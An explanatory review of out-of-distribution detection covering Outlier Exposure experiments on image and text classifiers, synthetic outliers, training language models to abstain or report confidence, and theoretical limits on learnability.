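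The group also fine-tuned two language models of newspaper text, one predicting words and the other predicting characters, to make uniform predictions on text from Wikipedia. A passage's OOD score was higher when the model assigned its words or characters a lower probability on average. The word model's FPR90 fell from 48.5% to 1.0%. The character model's fell only from 99.0% to 89.4%, so it was still nearly useless for catching 90% of the outliers, although its AUROC rose from 77.5% to 86.3%, which means it ranked passages better overall.

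### Far-OOD and near-OOD images

Bitterwolf and colleagues give results for each test set, which show where the improvement comes from. They used photographs from OpenImages as training outliers. They count ID images as positives, so their FPR95 is the share of outliers the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID images. Random scoring would give 95%.

| Test outliers | CIFAR-10, plain | CIFAR-10, OE | CIFAR-100, plain | CIFAR-100, OE |
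|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 17.5% | 0.0% | 22.6% | 0.7% |
| Smooth noise | 65.8% | 0.0% | 71.0% | 0.1% |
| Classrooms | 50.0% | 0.0% | 78.3% | 0.0% |
| House numbers | 47.9% | 9.6% | 75.5% | 47.4% |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 53.4% | 42.3% | 77.4% | 77.4% |
| The other CIFAR dataset | 60.4% | 54.1% | 80.6% | 84.6% |

Far-OOD detection improved greatly. Both classifiers learned to reject images of classrooms and smooth noise almost perfectly, although the training outliers came from other sources. Near-OOD detection barely improved for CIFAR-10 and got slightly worse for CIFAR-100. The rise from 80.6% to 84.6% comes from a single run, so it could be partly due to chance.

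In the ten-run averages of Hendrycks and colleagues, Outlier Exposure also barely helped the CIFAR-100 classifier detect CIFAR-10 images as outliers. Its FPR95 fell from 64.9% to 62.1%, and its AUROC rose from 75.4% to 75.7%. The scene classifier did not improve on scenes from 69 categories it had never seen. Its FPR95 on them was 87.3% before Outlier Exposure and 87.5% after, while on icons it fell from 59.1% to zero. The density model they fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 improved much more on textures, where its FPR95 fell from 96.8% to 48.9%, than on CIFAR-100, where it fell from 96.1% to 89.8%.

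In the medical example, this pattern means that training on unrelated images might hardly help the network detect a new disease that looks like a known one.

Near-OOD detection did improve in some cases. In experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, outlier training reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 43.5% to 28.0% and raised its AUROC from 87.9% to 93.3%. The training outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR was made, and probably included many pictures of CIFAR-100's classes, so this is a weak test of whether the network recognises kinds of image it never saw.

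The Tiny ImageNet classifier improved even more on near-OOD images. On test photographs from 800 other ImageNet classes, its FPR95 fell from 67.3% to 11.6%. The training outliers did not include these photographs but came from the larger ImageNet collection, so the two sets had much in common.

The results for OpenImages also suggest that the source of the images matters. After Outlier Exposure, Bitterwolf and colleagues' CIFAR-100 classifier accepted only 1.3% of held-out OpenImages pictures, compared with 80.8% for the plain classifier, but it still accepted 77.4% of pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images. Both collections contain a wide variety of photographs. One explanation is that the network learned partly to recognise how OpenImages pictures look when shrunk to CIFAR's size, whatever they show. Another is that some of the tiny images show objects from CIFAR-100's classes, in which case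 the classifier is right to be confident about them.

The way one scores an input can shift performance between far-OOD and near-OOD images. For networks with a none class, Bitterwolf and colleagues compared s1, which uses that class alone, with s2, the highest probability for a real class:

| ID data and test outliers | Plain classifier | None class, s1 | None class, s2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 47.9% | 2.4% | 7.5% |
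| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 75.5% | 11.6% | 37.1% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 images | 60.4% | 72.0% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 images | 80.6% | 93.9% | 84.5% |

The none class by itself does best on house numbers and worst on the other CIFAR dataset, where it does worse than a classifier that never saw an outlier. For the CIFAR-100 network, its FPR95 there is 93.9%, close to the 95% of random scoring. This is because the none class was trained to separate OpenImages pictures from CIFAR-100 ones. A CIFAR-10 picture looks much more like a CIFAR-100 picture, so a low probability for "none" is correct for that task.

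### Distance from the ID data is not enough

Some far-OOD inputs also remain hard to detect. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with Outlier Exposure on photographs of objects. It became better at detecting most kinds of semantic shift in their tests, but not at detecting MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They suggest this is because MNIST differs so much from natural images.

This seems to conflict with the house-number classifier, which learned to detect emojis by training on photographs. One possible explanation is that the features that separate house numbers from photographs in general capture much of what house numbers look like, while those that separate ten classes of photographs from other photographs may not help detect a white digit on a black background.

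Even noise can be hard to detect after this training. For the Tiny ImageNet classifier of Hendrycks and colleagues, Outlier Exposure reduced the FPR95 from 79.4% to zero on blobs, but only from 51.7% to 49.0% on noise in which each value is randomly −1 or 1. The choice of score can be part of the problem. Fine-tuning trains all 200 class probabilities for outliers towards 1/200, but the usual score uses only the largest. When Hendrycks and colleagues instead scored each image by the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the whole prediction, the AUROC on another kind of noise, drawn from a normal distribution, rose from 76.5% to 97.1%. The network had learned to respond differently to this noise, but its largest probability mostly did not reflect that.

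Li and colleagues tested more directly whether similarity to the training outliers predicts success. They trained a small network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboard and porcupine, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a "none" class. They tested it on the remaining CIFAR-100 classes. They measured how similar each new class was to the training classes by computing the cosine of the angle between their vectors from BERT, a language model that represents text as vectors.

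The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to the none class. Both resemble cups, which were among its training outliers. It failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the ID classes. This is the same problem as with the wolf and the pictures of furniture. A hamster is unlikely to appear among ID images such as keyboards and porcupines, but it is even less likely to appear among outliers such as cups and skyscrapers, so even an ideal network would classify it as ID.

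The experiment used only two outlier classes, so it does not show that a large web collection would fail in the same way. Similarity between words is also an imperfect measure of similarity between images. For example, BERT may place "mouse" near "keyboard" because of computer mice, although CIFAR-100's mice are animals. But the experiment's main finding agrees with the near-OOD results from much larger outlier sets. Detection depends on whether a new input has more in common with the training outliers than with the ID data.

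Li and colleagues conclude that a none class works only if its training examples are representative of the outliers the network will receive. They consider this requirement unrealistic in many applications, such as self-driving cars, where unfamiliar inputs differ each time. The house-number experiment suggests that their conclusion is too pessimistic when the ID data are narrow and almost everything else looks very different. It is much more plausible for a classifier with many varied classes.

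### Unknown answers in language models

Developers can also train language models to say "I don't know" or to report their confidence. A similar question is whether a model that learns to admit ignorance in some subjects will do so in others.

An unknown answer is different from an OOD input. A photograph of a wolf is OOD for every classifier trained on cats and dogs, because that depends only on the source of the photograph. Whether an answer is unknown depends on the model. Suppose a quiz has one question about when Marie Curie died and another about when an obscure chemist died. The two questions have the same form and come from the same source, but a model may be able to answer only the first. A model might also correctly answer a strangely worded question about Curie that is unlike anything in its training data.

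The remedies also differ, because the model could learn the chemist's year of death from one more document, whereas a cat-dog classifier has no correct label to learn for an aeroplane. Teaching a model to say "I don't know" is therefore closer to teaching it to predict its own mistakes than to OOD detection.

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) create training data from a model's mistakes. They ask the model every question in a training set and compare its answers with the correct ones. They then fine-tune it on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" if the model was originally right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes the method as broadly adopted and applies it to models that retrieve documents before answering, using a refusal such as "I don't know" as the target for unknown questions. Whether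 a question counts as unknown then depends on the retrieved documents as well as the model, because a document can supply an answer that the model lacks.

To test transfer, Zhang and colleagues trained on half of the subject areas in a dataset and tested on the other half. They used ParaRel, a set of factual questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The measure was average precision, which ranks a model's answers by confidence and is high when the correct answers come first. With two correct answers out of four, it is 100% if they are ranked first and second, and 42% if they are third and fourth. These are the results on the unseen areas, compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions:

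| Model | ParaRel, ordinary | ParaRel, R-Tuning | MMLU, ordinary | MMLU, R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 68.4% | 69.4% | 26.1% | 24.8% |
| LLaMA-7B | 78.1% | 74.6% | 66.4% | 68.7% |
| LLaMA-13B | 64.1% | 77.3% | 67.4% | 77.4% |

R-Tuning did better than ordinary fine-tuning in four of the six comparisons on new subject areas, and in all six on the subject areas used in training. The smallest model's MMLU scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so they are little evidence about abstention. The largest model, 13B, gained the most, but its gain on ParaRel is partly due to a weak baseline. With ordinary fine-tuning it scored much lower than the 7B model, and even with R-Tuning it did not quite reach the 7B model's 78.1%.

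Zhang and colleagues call refusal a "meta-skill" that carries over to new tasks. They also trained on a mixture of five datasets and got better average precision on a sixth, unseen one. The results support some transfer, but the evidence from unseen subjects is mixed.

One variant of the method labels questions without using the correct answers. It samples ten answers to each question from the model and marks the half of the questions with the most inconsistent answers as "unsure". On unseen subject areas, this variant's average precision was 2.5 to 11.8 points higher than that of an ordinary fine-tuned model whose confidence came from sampling ten answers at test time. Some of this improvement may come from better answers rather than better uncertainty estimates, because average precision also rises when a model answers more questions correctly, as the variant generally did.

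Unanswerable questions are a better analogue of an unseen kind of outlier. Some rest on a false premise and others mention an invented concept, so no training on facts could supply the right answer. After R-Tuning, the 7B model refused 95–99% of the questions in three such datasets, while the ordinary fine-tuned model refused 18–35%, even though its prompt allowed it to refuse. These figures need to be compared with how often the models refuse answerable questions, since a model that refused everything would score 100%.

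### Training a model to report its confidence

In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) tested language models on both answerable and unanswerable questions. They collected a model's answers to about 20,000 questions from a range of datasets, graded each answer as right or wrong, and trained the model to predict the grade. Their best method, LoRA with a prompt, adds a small number of trainable weights and asks the model whether the proposed answer is correct. A penalty keeps the model's other predictions close to those of the original model.

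After training, the model's confidence was well calibrated on answerable questions. On unanswerable questions, it was less confident than the original model was when asked whether its answer was correct. The training questions had known answers, so this is evidence that the training transferred to a new kind of question without making the model less confident in general.

The estimates also transferred to new subjects. The data used to train them contained almost no social science, but they worked about as well on social science questions as on other parts of MMLU. This is an easier test than recognising an unseen kind of image, however, because the model's earlier training presumably included plenty of social science.

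Transfer to a new format was harder. Kapoor and colleagues trained on multiple-choice questions and tested on questions where the model had to write its own answer, then did the reverse. The first direction was more difficult, and a small network that used the original model's fixed internal features did not transfer well. Training through the model itself transferred well, and even outperformed a small network trained on written answers.

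About 1,000 graded answers were almost as useful for this procedure as 20,000. But the estimates were still far from perfect, with an average ECE of 10.8% and an average AUROC of 71.6% across six models. Here, AUROC is the probability that a random correct answer gets more confidence than a random wrong one.

A model could learn to estimate its confidence by recognising difficult topics, without judging the answers. To test this, Kapoor and colleagues kept the original grades but replaced the answers in the training data with incorrect ones. A model trained on this data could predict the grades only from patterns in the questions, such as frequent wrong answers to questions about law. It did about as well as the small network on fixed features, but significantly worse than a model trained on the real answers. The full method therefore seems to use both a topic's difficulty and some judgement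 of whether an answer fits the question.

Judging whether a model's answer is correct does not appear to require special access to that model's own knowledge. Mistral 7B predicted which of LLaMA-2 7B's answers were correct better than LLaMA-2 7B did itself. A high confidence estimate may therefore mean that the answer looks correct to a capable model, whether or not that model produced it.

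## Which training outliers help, and can they be synthetic?

The choice of outliers matters a great deal, because a network trained on them tends to reject a new kind of image only if that image resembles the outliers more than it resembles the ID data. A modest number of varied, real images seems to work best, if they differ from the ID data in what they show and not just in how they were collected or processed. Synthetic outliers are easier to get, but most of the kinds tested so far help much less.

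### Number and variety

Outlier Exposure doesn't need many images. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned their classifiers so briefly that they often used only about 1% of 80 Million Tiny Images. When they limited themselves to 50,000 images from the collection, detection hardly got worse.

To study the effect of outlier variety, they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which averages precision over all levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that are flagged. These tests used one OOD input for every five ID inputs, so random scoring would give an AUPR of about 17%.

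| Training outliers for CIFAR-10 | Mean AUPR |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2% |
| 10 CIFAR-100 classes | 78.5% |
| 30 CIFAR-100 classes | 85.1% |
| 50 CIFAR-100 classes | 85.3% |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 90.5% |

The first and last rows come from the group's main experiment, which also used CIFAR-100 as a test set, so they may not be exactly comparable with the other rows.

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the diversity of the outliers matters, not just their number. The three middle rows are weak evidence for this because CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so going from 10 to 30 classes also triples the number of images, unless the group held the total fixed. It is better to compare all of CIFAR-100 with an equally large sample of the web collection. Classes beyond the fiftieth barely helped, so all 50,000 CIFAR-100 images would give an AUPR of around 85%, while 50,000 web images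 give nearly 90%. The difference probably comes from the greater variety of the web images, although it may also help that CIFAR itself was drawn from that web collection.

In the reverse experiment, CIFAR-10 images hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier, even though there are 50,000 of them. Having only ten outlier classes can't fully explain this, since ten classes helped the CIFAR-10 classifier a lot. The breadth of the ID data probably matters too. A network can separate CIFAR-10's ten kinds of animal and vehicle from CIFAR-100 by learning what those ten look like and treating everything else as ID. This lowers the training loss but doesn't help the network detect textures or house numbers.

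If a collection of outliers is varied enough, its source can matter little. For the film-review classifier, outliers from Project Gutenberg books gave a mean AUROC of 90.1%, compared with 89.3% for Wikipedia sentences.

### Replacing 80 Million Tiny Images

The web collection behind the original CIFAR results has since been withdrawn, so *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2022) uses ImageNet photographs shrunk to CIFAR's size instead. With these outliers, Outlier Exposure reduced the mean FPR95 from 52.4% to 22.8% on CIFAR-10, from 81.0% to 54.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 22.4% to 2.1% on house numbers. Bitterwolf and colleagues also got large improvements with OpenImages, so the main result doesn't depend on the withdrawn collection.

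However, one of the more impressive near-OOD results may well depend on overlap between the training outliers and the test classes. With the web collection as outliers, a CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC on CIFAR-100 images rose by 5.4 points. With the ImageNet outliers Kristiadi and colleagues used, it rose only from 89.8% to 90.1%. The groups used different networks and training schedules, so the comparison isn't controlled, but the gap is consistent with the suspicion that the web collection contained many pictures of CIFAR-100's classes.

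Suitable outliers are harder to find for specialised applications. Kristiadi and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to obtain them for tasks such as medical analysis. For detecting a new disease on a scan, the most useful outliers would presumably be scans of other diseases from the same machines, but general web collections contain few of these.

### Irrelevant cues

Training outliers should differ from in-distribution data only in the features the network should use to detect them. Otherwise the network can reduce the loss by relying on an easy cue, such as formatting, and learn little else, a problem called shortcut learning.

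Before fine-tuning their character-level language model, Hendrycks and colleagues converted the Wikipedia outliers to lowercase and removed any characters that never appear in the newspaper data. Without that step, a model could recognise many outliers by a capital letter or an unusual symbol, which would not help it detect an email written in ordinary lowercase letters. They report that such preprocessing significantly improved detection in their text experiments, but give no figures.

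A cue shared by the training and test outliers can also make a method look better than it is. Kristiadi and colleagues trained a classifier on film reviews and tested it on three other sets of text. With Outlier Exposure, its FPR95 fell from 100% to 0% on all three. A change this large may mean that some simple feature separates the reviews from all the other text. If so, we can't infer much from this result about harder cases.

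Networks often recognize image outliers by differences between datasets, such as sharpness, framing and compression. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that even the method used to resize images can reveal which ones are outliers.

### Outlier collections that contain ID classes

Training rewards the network more for learning such cues if the outlier collection contains some of the ID classes. Suppose a tenth of the outliers for a cat-dog classifier are cats and dogs that look just like the ID ones. A photograph of a cat with density d under the ID data then has density 0.1d under the outliers, and with λ = 1 the ideal p(i|x) is 1/1.1, or 0.91. This would lower confidence only slightly. But the network can reduce its training loss further by distinguishing the ID cats from the outlier cats, which it can only do using cues to which collection each photograph came from.

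*Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies detection in which a photograph of a cat counts as ID for a cat-dog classifier whichever dataset it comes from. Unlike the usual definition, which depends on the source dataset, this one penalises a network that has merely learned to recognise datasets.

Their CIFAR-10 experiment uses Tiny ImageNet, which contains some images from CIFAR-10's classes and many from other classes. Outlier Exposure on the whole collection had a mean FPR95 of 50.5%, with ID images as the positives, compared with 46.0% for an ordinary classifier trained without outliers. The two results come from separate comparisons, possibly with different training settings, so they don't prove that the outliers did harm, but they don't show the large improvement found in other experiments.

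Peng and colleagues clean the collection automatically:

1. They train the classifier on labelled CIFAR-10 images for 30 passes and record the negative energy of each image, which is usually higher for ID images.
2. They use the 90th and 30th percentiles of these scores as thresholds.
3. An unlabelled image that scores above the upper threshold joins the ID data, with the network's predicted class as its label. An image below the lower threshold becomes an outlier.
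4. The network ignores images between the thresholds in that pass. It sorts the whole collection again before the next pass.
5. After the last pass, they retrain the network on the final selection.

They also add a loss that draws the features of each class together and separates them from outlier features. The full method reduced the FPR95 to 13.1%. Retraining without this loss raised it only to 14.7%, so most of the gain must come from other parts of the method. Without the middle group of ignored images, the FPR95 was 20.5%.

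The lower threshold controls how much an image may resemble the ID data and still serve as an outlier. The group tried a range of values while keeping the upper threshold at the 90th percentile:

| Lower threshold (percentile of ID scores) | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 49.1% |
| 1 | 34.9% |
| 5 | 19.3% |
| 10 | 13.7% |
| 30 | 13.1% |
| 50 | 14.2% |

At the 0th percentile, only images that score below every labelled image become outliers. The network already scores these as the least familiar, and training on them alone helped very little. Including closer outliers helped much more, but raising the threshold also increases the number of outliers, so closeness may not explain the whole improvement.

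The upper threshold also matters. With the lower threshold at the 10th percentile, reducing the upper one from the 90th to the 60th raised the FPR95 from 13.7% to 85.3%, probably because many real outliers were then added to the training data labeled as cats, dogs or trucks.

There are two reasons to be careful with the 13.1% figure. Tiny ImageNet provides both the training outliers and one of the six test sets, and the thresholds are the best of those tried on this same benchmark. The method was also much less successful on CIFAR-100, where its FPR95 was 60.4%, though this was still below the 80.1% for Outlier Exposure on the unfiltered images.

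### Choosing hard outliers

A hard outlier is an input from outside the known classes that the classifier confidently assigns to one of them, such as a wolf that it labels a dog. Outlier Exposure already gives these outliers somewhat more weight, because the gradient of its penalty with respect to each logit is the class probability minus 1/K, where K is the number of known classes. In a cat-dog classifier, the gradient on the dog logit is 0.49 for an outlier predicted to be a dog with 99% probability, but only 0.10 for one predicted to be a dog with 60% probability.

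Hard example mining gives the most difficult outliers extra weight. Hendrycks and colleagues found that it improved detection of the hardest test outliers but made the network slightly worse at detecting noise and similar images. They conclude that training on hard examples doesn't necessarily prepare a network to detect other kinds of outlier. The network may need little correction on an easy outlier at first, but if that outlier has almost no weight in the loss, the network can become confident about it later.

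Mining also has a weakness when the outlier collection contains ID classes. If dogs are an ID class and the outliers include a dog, a good classifier will be very confident about it, so mining will treat it as one of the hardest outliers and give it extra weight. Peng and colleagues do the opposite and remove the outlier images that look most like ID data. The two approaches can be combined by removing the likely ID images first and then favouring the hardest of the rest, but this requires telling a real dog from a wolf that the network mistakes for a dog.

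### Noise

Noise outliers are the easiest to produce, but the evidence on whether they help seems contradictory. Hendrycks and colleagues used ID images with added noise as outliers. The classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and was no better at detecting new kinds of outlier. Kristiadi and colleagues used "smooth noise", made by shuffling the pixels of the training images, blurring the result and rescaling its contrast. On CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure with smooth noise reduced the mean FPR95 from 52.4% to 31.0%.

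A noisy photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so only the speckle marks it as an outlier. A network trained on such outliers has no reason to reject a clean photograph of an aeroplane, which has no speckle. Smooth noise is made by shuffling a photograph's pixels, which destroys the cat, and then blurring the result, which removes the speckle. To recognise smooth noise, the network has to learn something about the shapes or fine detail in ordinary photographs.

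The tests also differed. The 31.0% average covers six test sets, and one of them is smooth noise, the same kind of image that the network trained on. The results for the other five add up to the reported average only if the FPR95 on smooth noise is about zero. These are the other five, with ImageNet outliers for comparison:

| Test outliers for CIFAR-10 | No outliers | Smooth noise | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
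| House numbers | 34.5% | 7.3% | 10.0% |
| Classrooms | 53.3% | 49.0% | 28.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.2% | 58.2% | 57.8% |
| Clothing | 42.4% | 44.9% | 26.8% |
| Uniform noise | 87.7% | 26.7% | 0.0% |
| Mean of these five | 55.8% | 37.2% | 24.5% |

Smooth noise helped a lot with house numbers and uniform noise, but little or not at all with the other three. House numbers are often blurry and have large areas of similar colour, which may be why they resemble smooth noise to the network. The benefit was even narrower for the CIFAR-100 classifier, whose FPR95 fell from 97.6% to 73.3% on uniform noise but changed by less than three percentage points on classrooms, clothing and CIFAR-10 images.

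Even the improvement on uniform noise is unreliable. Kristiadi and colleagues also trained a version of the CIFAR-10 network with an approximately Bayesian last layer. Outlier Exposure with smooth noise raised this network's FPR95 on uniform noise from 13.8% to 100%, meaning it accepted every uniform noise example as in-distribution. With ImageNet outliers, the FPR95 was zero.

The experiments also differ in how the networks were trained. Hendrycks and colleagues usually fine-tuned a finished classifier for ten passes, while Kristiadi and colleagues trained on both kinds of data for 100. Hendrycks and colleagues also give no figures for their noise experiment, so it is hard to judge how badly noise failed. But the two findings mostly agree that noise is a poor substitute for real outliers on photographs of unfamiliar things.

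Distorted images can still be useful for tuning a single hyperparameter, which requires much less information than training a whole network. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the weight λ using validation outliers that they mostly made from ID images, for example by cutting an image into 16 patches and rearranging them, averaging two images or inverting the colours.

### Generated images

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains one network to produce images and another to tell them from real ones. In 2018, Kimin Lee and colleagues adapted the GAN to generate images near a classifier's decision boundary, while training the classifier to be uncertain about them. If this works, the generated images would be hard outliers by design.

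Hendrycks and colleagues ran this method with its default settings, then fine-tuned the resulting classifier with Outlier Exposure on real images. For FPR95 here, OOD inputs are the positive class.

| ID data and metric | Plain classifier | With GAN | With GAN, then real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AUROC | 88.1% | 89.6% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10, FPR95 | 32.3% | 37.3% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-100, AUROC | 67.2% | 69.3% | 77.9% |
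| CIFAR-100, FPR95 | 66.6% | 66.2% | 49.0% |

The GAN slightly improved the overall ranking of images, as measured by AUROC, but on CIFAR-10 it caused more false alarms when the detector was set to catch 95% of the outliers. Real outliers helped much more on both measures. There is also no sign that the GAN made real outliers more effective, since Outlier Exposure without a GAN reached an AUROC of 97.8% on CIFAR-10 in the main experiment, though with a slightly different network.

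This is a harder test than that of Lee and colleagues, who tuned a separate model on samples from each test set. Hendrycks and colleagues didn't try the method on larger images or text because the GAN couldn't generate them reliably. Image generators have improved a lot since then, so the result shows only that this GAN was a poor source of outliers.

### Outliers in feature space

Another option is to skip the image and generate only the features a network would compute from it. Peng and colleagues describe a method called VOS, which estimates how the features of each ID class are distributed and samples "virtual outliers" from the regions where that class is unlikely. For a cat-dog classifier, these would be points around the edges of the cat and dog clusters.

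This avoids the difficulty of generating realistic pictures, but the virtual outliers depend on features the network learned from ID data. If the network's features for an unfamiliar animal fall in the middle of the cat cluster, a virtual outlier at the edge won't directly help detect it. Li and colleagues found that the features of cats and unseen dogs overlap in this way. Training on virtual outliers may still change the features enough to separate the two, but the network has no pictures of dogs to learn from.

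*BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) instead generates features between the classes. It relies on neural collapse, a pattern that often appears late in a classifier's training. In this pattern, the features of each class cluster tightly around their mean, and the class means are roughly equally far from a common centre and from one another.

BootOOD first trains an ordinary classifier until it approaches this state. It then takes the features hᵢ and hⱼ of two images from different classes and mixes them:

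h = a·hᵢ + (1 − a)·hⱼ

where a is a random number between 0 and 1. An extra output head trains the network to place these mixed features closer to the centre than real ID features are. A further penalty makes them point away from the directions that the classifier associates with known classes. The extra head is only for training, and at test time one can use an ordinary score such as the largest class probability.

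The geometry shows why distance from the centre is a natural choice. Suppose there are C classes, each with its mean at distance r. Under neural collapse, the cosine of the angle between any two means is −1/(C − 1). The squared distance of their midpoint from the centre is then

(r²/2) · (1 − 1/(C − 1))

With ten classes, the midpoint's squared distance from the centre is 0.44r², so it is about two-thirds as far from the centre as the class means are. Mixed features therefore already tend to lie closer to the centre, and the training increases this difference. Wang and colleagues argue that requiring outliers to lie closer to the centre is easier to satisfy than earlier methods' requirement that they lie at right angles to every known class, which is unrealistic for an outlier that resembles one of those classes.

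The method needs no external images, so it avoids both contaminated collections and cues from a second dataset. Wang and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, it outperforms earlier methods that use no real outliers and is competitive with the best methods that do. If other groups can reproduce these results, they would be the strongest evidence so far for synthetic outliers.

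Its main assumption is that near-OOD images have features between those of the known classes. That seems reasonable for an animal that shares features with both cats and dogs. It is less obvious for a wolf, whose features the network may not distinguish from a dog's.

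## What can a finite set of outliers guarantee?

Suppose a detector rejects all of 50,000 outliers from one source, none of which it saw in training. If its true error rate on that source were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)^50,000, which falls below 5% once p exceeds 0.006%. We can therefore be 95% confident that the detector accepts no more than about six in 100,000 outliers from that source.

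This gives no bound for any other source. Two detectors for a cat-dog classifier could both reject every picture of furniture while only one of them also rejects wolves. No number of furniture pictures can show which one rejects wolves. A guarantee about wolves needs an assumption that connects wolves to the furniture or to the ID data.

### When detection is learnable

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study which assumptions are enough. Their learner receives n labelled ID examples and no outliers. It chooses a classifier from a set H, such as all networks of a given shape, and this classifier should label ID inputs correctly and flag OOD ones. The risk R is the classifier's average loss when a share α of the inputs are OOD. Detection is learnable over a family of possible ID and OOD distributions if a single algorithm A satisfies

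E[R(A(S)) − inf R(h)] ≤ ε(n)

for every pair of distributions in the family and every α below 1. Here S is the training sample, inf R(h) is the lowest risk that classifiers in H can approach, and ε(n) must fall to zero as n grows.

They prove that learnability requires

inf R(h) = (1 − α) inf R_in(h) + α inf R_out(h)

where R_in and R_out are the risks on ID and OOD inputs alone. In other words, H must contain classifiers that are nearly the best on both kinds of input at once. The ID sample carries no information about α, so the learner's choice has to work whether outliers are rare or common.

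Overlap between the distributions can break this condition. Suppose 10% of ID images and 10% of OOD images look exactly alike, and the only task is to separate ID from OOD. A detector that accepts everything makes no errors on ID images, and one that rejects everything makes none on OOD images, so the right-hand side is zero. With α = 0.5, however, the look-alikes make up 10% of all inputs, and any detector misclassifies half of them, so the left-hand side is at least 5%.

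Therefore, no algorithm can learn detection for all possible pairs of distributions unless H contains only one way to divide inputs into ID and OOD. Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for AUROC, so choosing a threshold isn't the only difficulty.

### Why separate distributions are not enough

Fang and colleagues show that detection is unlearnable even over all non-overlapping pairs if H has a finite VC dimension (a measure of how many different labellings its classifiers can produce) and meets some mild further conditions. Networks of a fixed size usually have a finite VC dimension. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves a stronger version, which places no limit on H and lets the learner choose how many ID samples to take.

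Points on a line illustrate the idea of the proof. Suppose the ID distribution consists of a million equally likely points between 0 and 1, and every OOD input is at one other point. The learner has seen 1,000 different ID points. A new point could be one of the remaining 999,000 or the location of all the outliers, and the learner can't tell which from its sample. If it accepts unseen points, it may miss every outlier, but if it rejects them, it rejects 99.9% of ID inputs.

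More samples would help if the learner knew there were only a million points. But the family also includes distributions with a billion or a trillion points, and a sample without repeats looks the same for all of them. Garov and Chaudhuri show that no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) for every non-overlapping pair. When half of the inputs are OOD, this bound is 25%, while accepting every input gives an error of 50%.

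### Assumptions that make detection learnable

Real data are less perverse than this, and several restrictions make detection learnable.

The simplest assumption that allows a guarantee is a known gap between in-distribution (ID) inputs and outliers. If every outlier is more than a distance τ from every possible ID input, the learner can accept whatever lies within τ of an ID training example and reject the rest. It then never accepts an outlier, and it wrongly rejects fewer ID inputs as the sample grows. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that a fixed sample size is enough if the ID data also lie in a region of known maximum width. But this sample size can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, and even a small CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values.

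They also show that a smoothness assumption can replace the gap assumption. If the distributions don't overlap and there is a limit on how fast the OOD density can change, that density must be close to zero near the ID data, so small balls around the training examples contain few outliers. This is one of the few positive results that allow near-OOD inputs, but the learning algorithm needs that limit in advance.

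Fang and colleagues consider a family of ID and OOD distribution pairs in which an equal mixture of the two covers a fixed region, with a density that is neither too low nor too high anywhere. Outliers must then fill any part of the region that the ID data leave empty, so a learner can infer where the outliers are from ID examples alone. Detection is learnable here if H is not too complex and contains a perfect classifier for every pair. The coverage assumption is strong, because real outliers need not fill the space around the ID data.

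Fang and colleagues also prove that fully connected networks of a suitable size can learn detection for all non-overlapping pairs of in-distribution and OOD data if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but with 256 levels for each pixel value, there are about 10^7398 possible CIFAR-sized images, so the result offers little practical reassurance. They call the feasibility of near-OOD detection an open question.

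Both papers assume that the learner sees no outliers, but their impossibility results still hold if it trains on a fixed outlier collection. Suppose an algorithm could learn detection for every OOD distribution with the help of pictures from OpenImages. Because those pictures stay the same whatever outliers come later, one could build them into the algorithm and obtain a learner that does the same from ID data alone, which the theorems rule out. Training outliers can therefore guarantee detection only if we assume something about how test outliers relate to them.

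### The gap between training and test outliers

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measure this relation by the Wasserstein distance W. This is the smallest average distance over which one would have to move the probability in one distribution to turn it into the other. With high probability, they show, a network trained with Outlier Exposure satisfies

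risk ≤ min [R_ID + λR_train] + λLW + O(1/√n) + O(1/√m)

The risk on the left is the network's ID loss plus λ times its loss on the test outliers. The minimum on the right is the best that any setting of the weights could achieve on the ID data and the training outliers. L is the most the outlier loss can change per unit of distance, and n and m are the numbers of ID examples and training outliers.

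As n and m grow, the last two terms vanish but λLW does not. If λ = 1, L = 0.2 and W = 3, this term adds 0.6 to the bound. With two classes, the outlier loss is 0.69 when the network splits its probability evenly and 1.29 when it is about 92% confident. So even if the network splits its probability evenly on every training outlier, the bound allows it to be about 92% confident on every test outlier.

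This is an upper bound, so a large gap doesn't prove that detection will fail. The bound also can't be calculated in advance, because W depends on unseen outliers, and L may be very large for a neural network.

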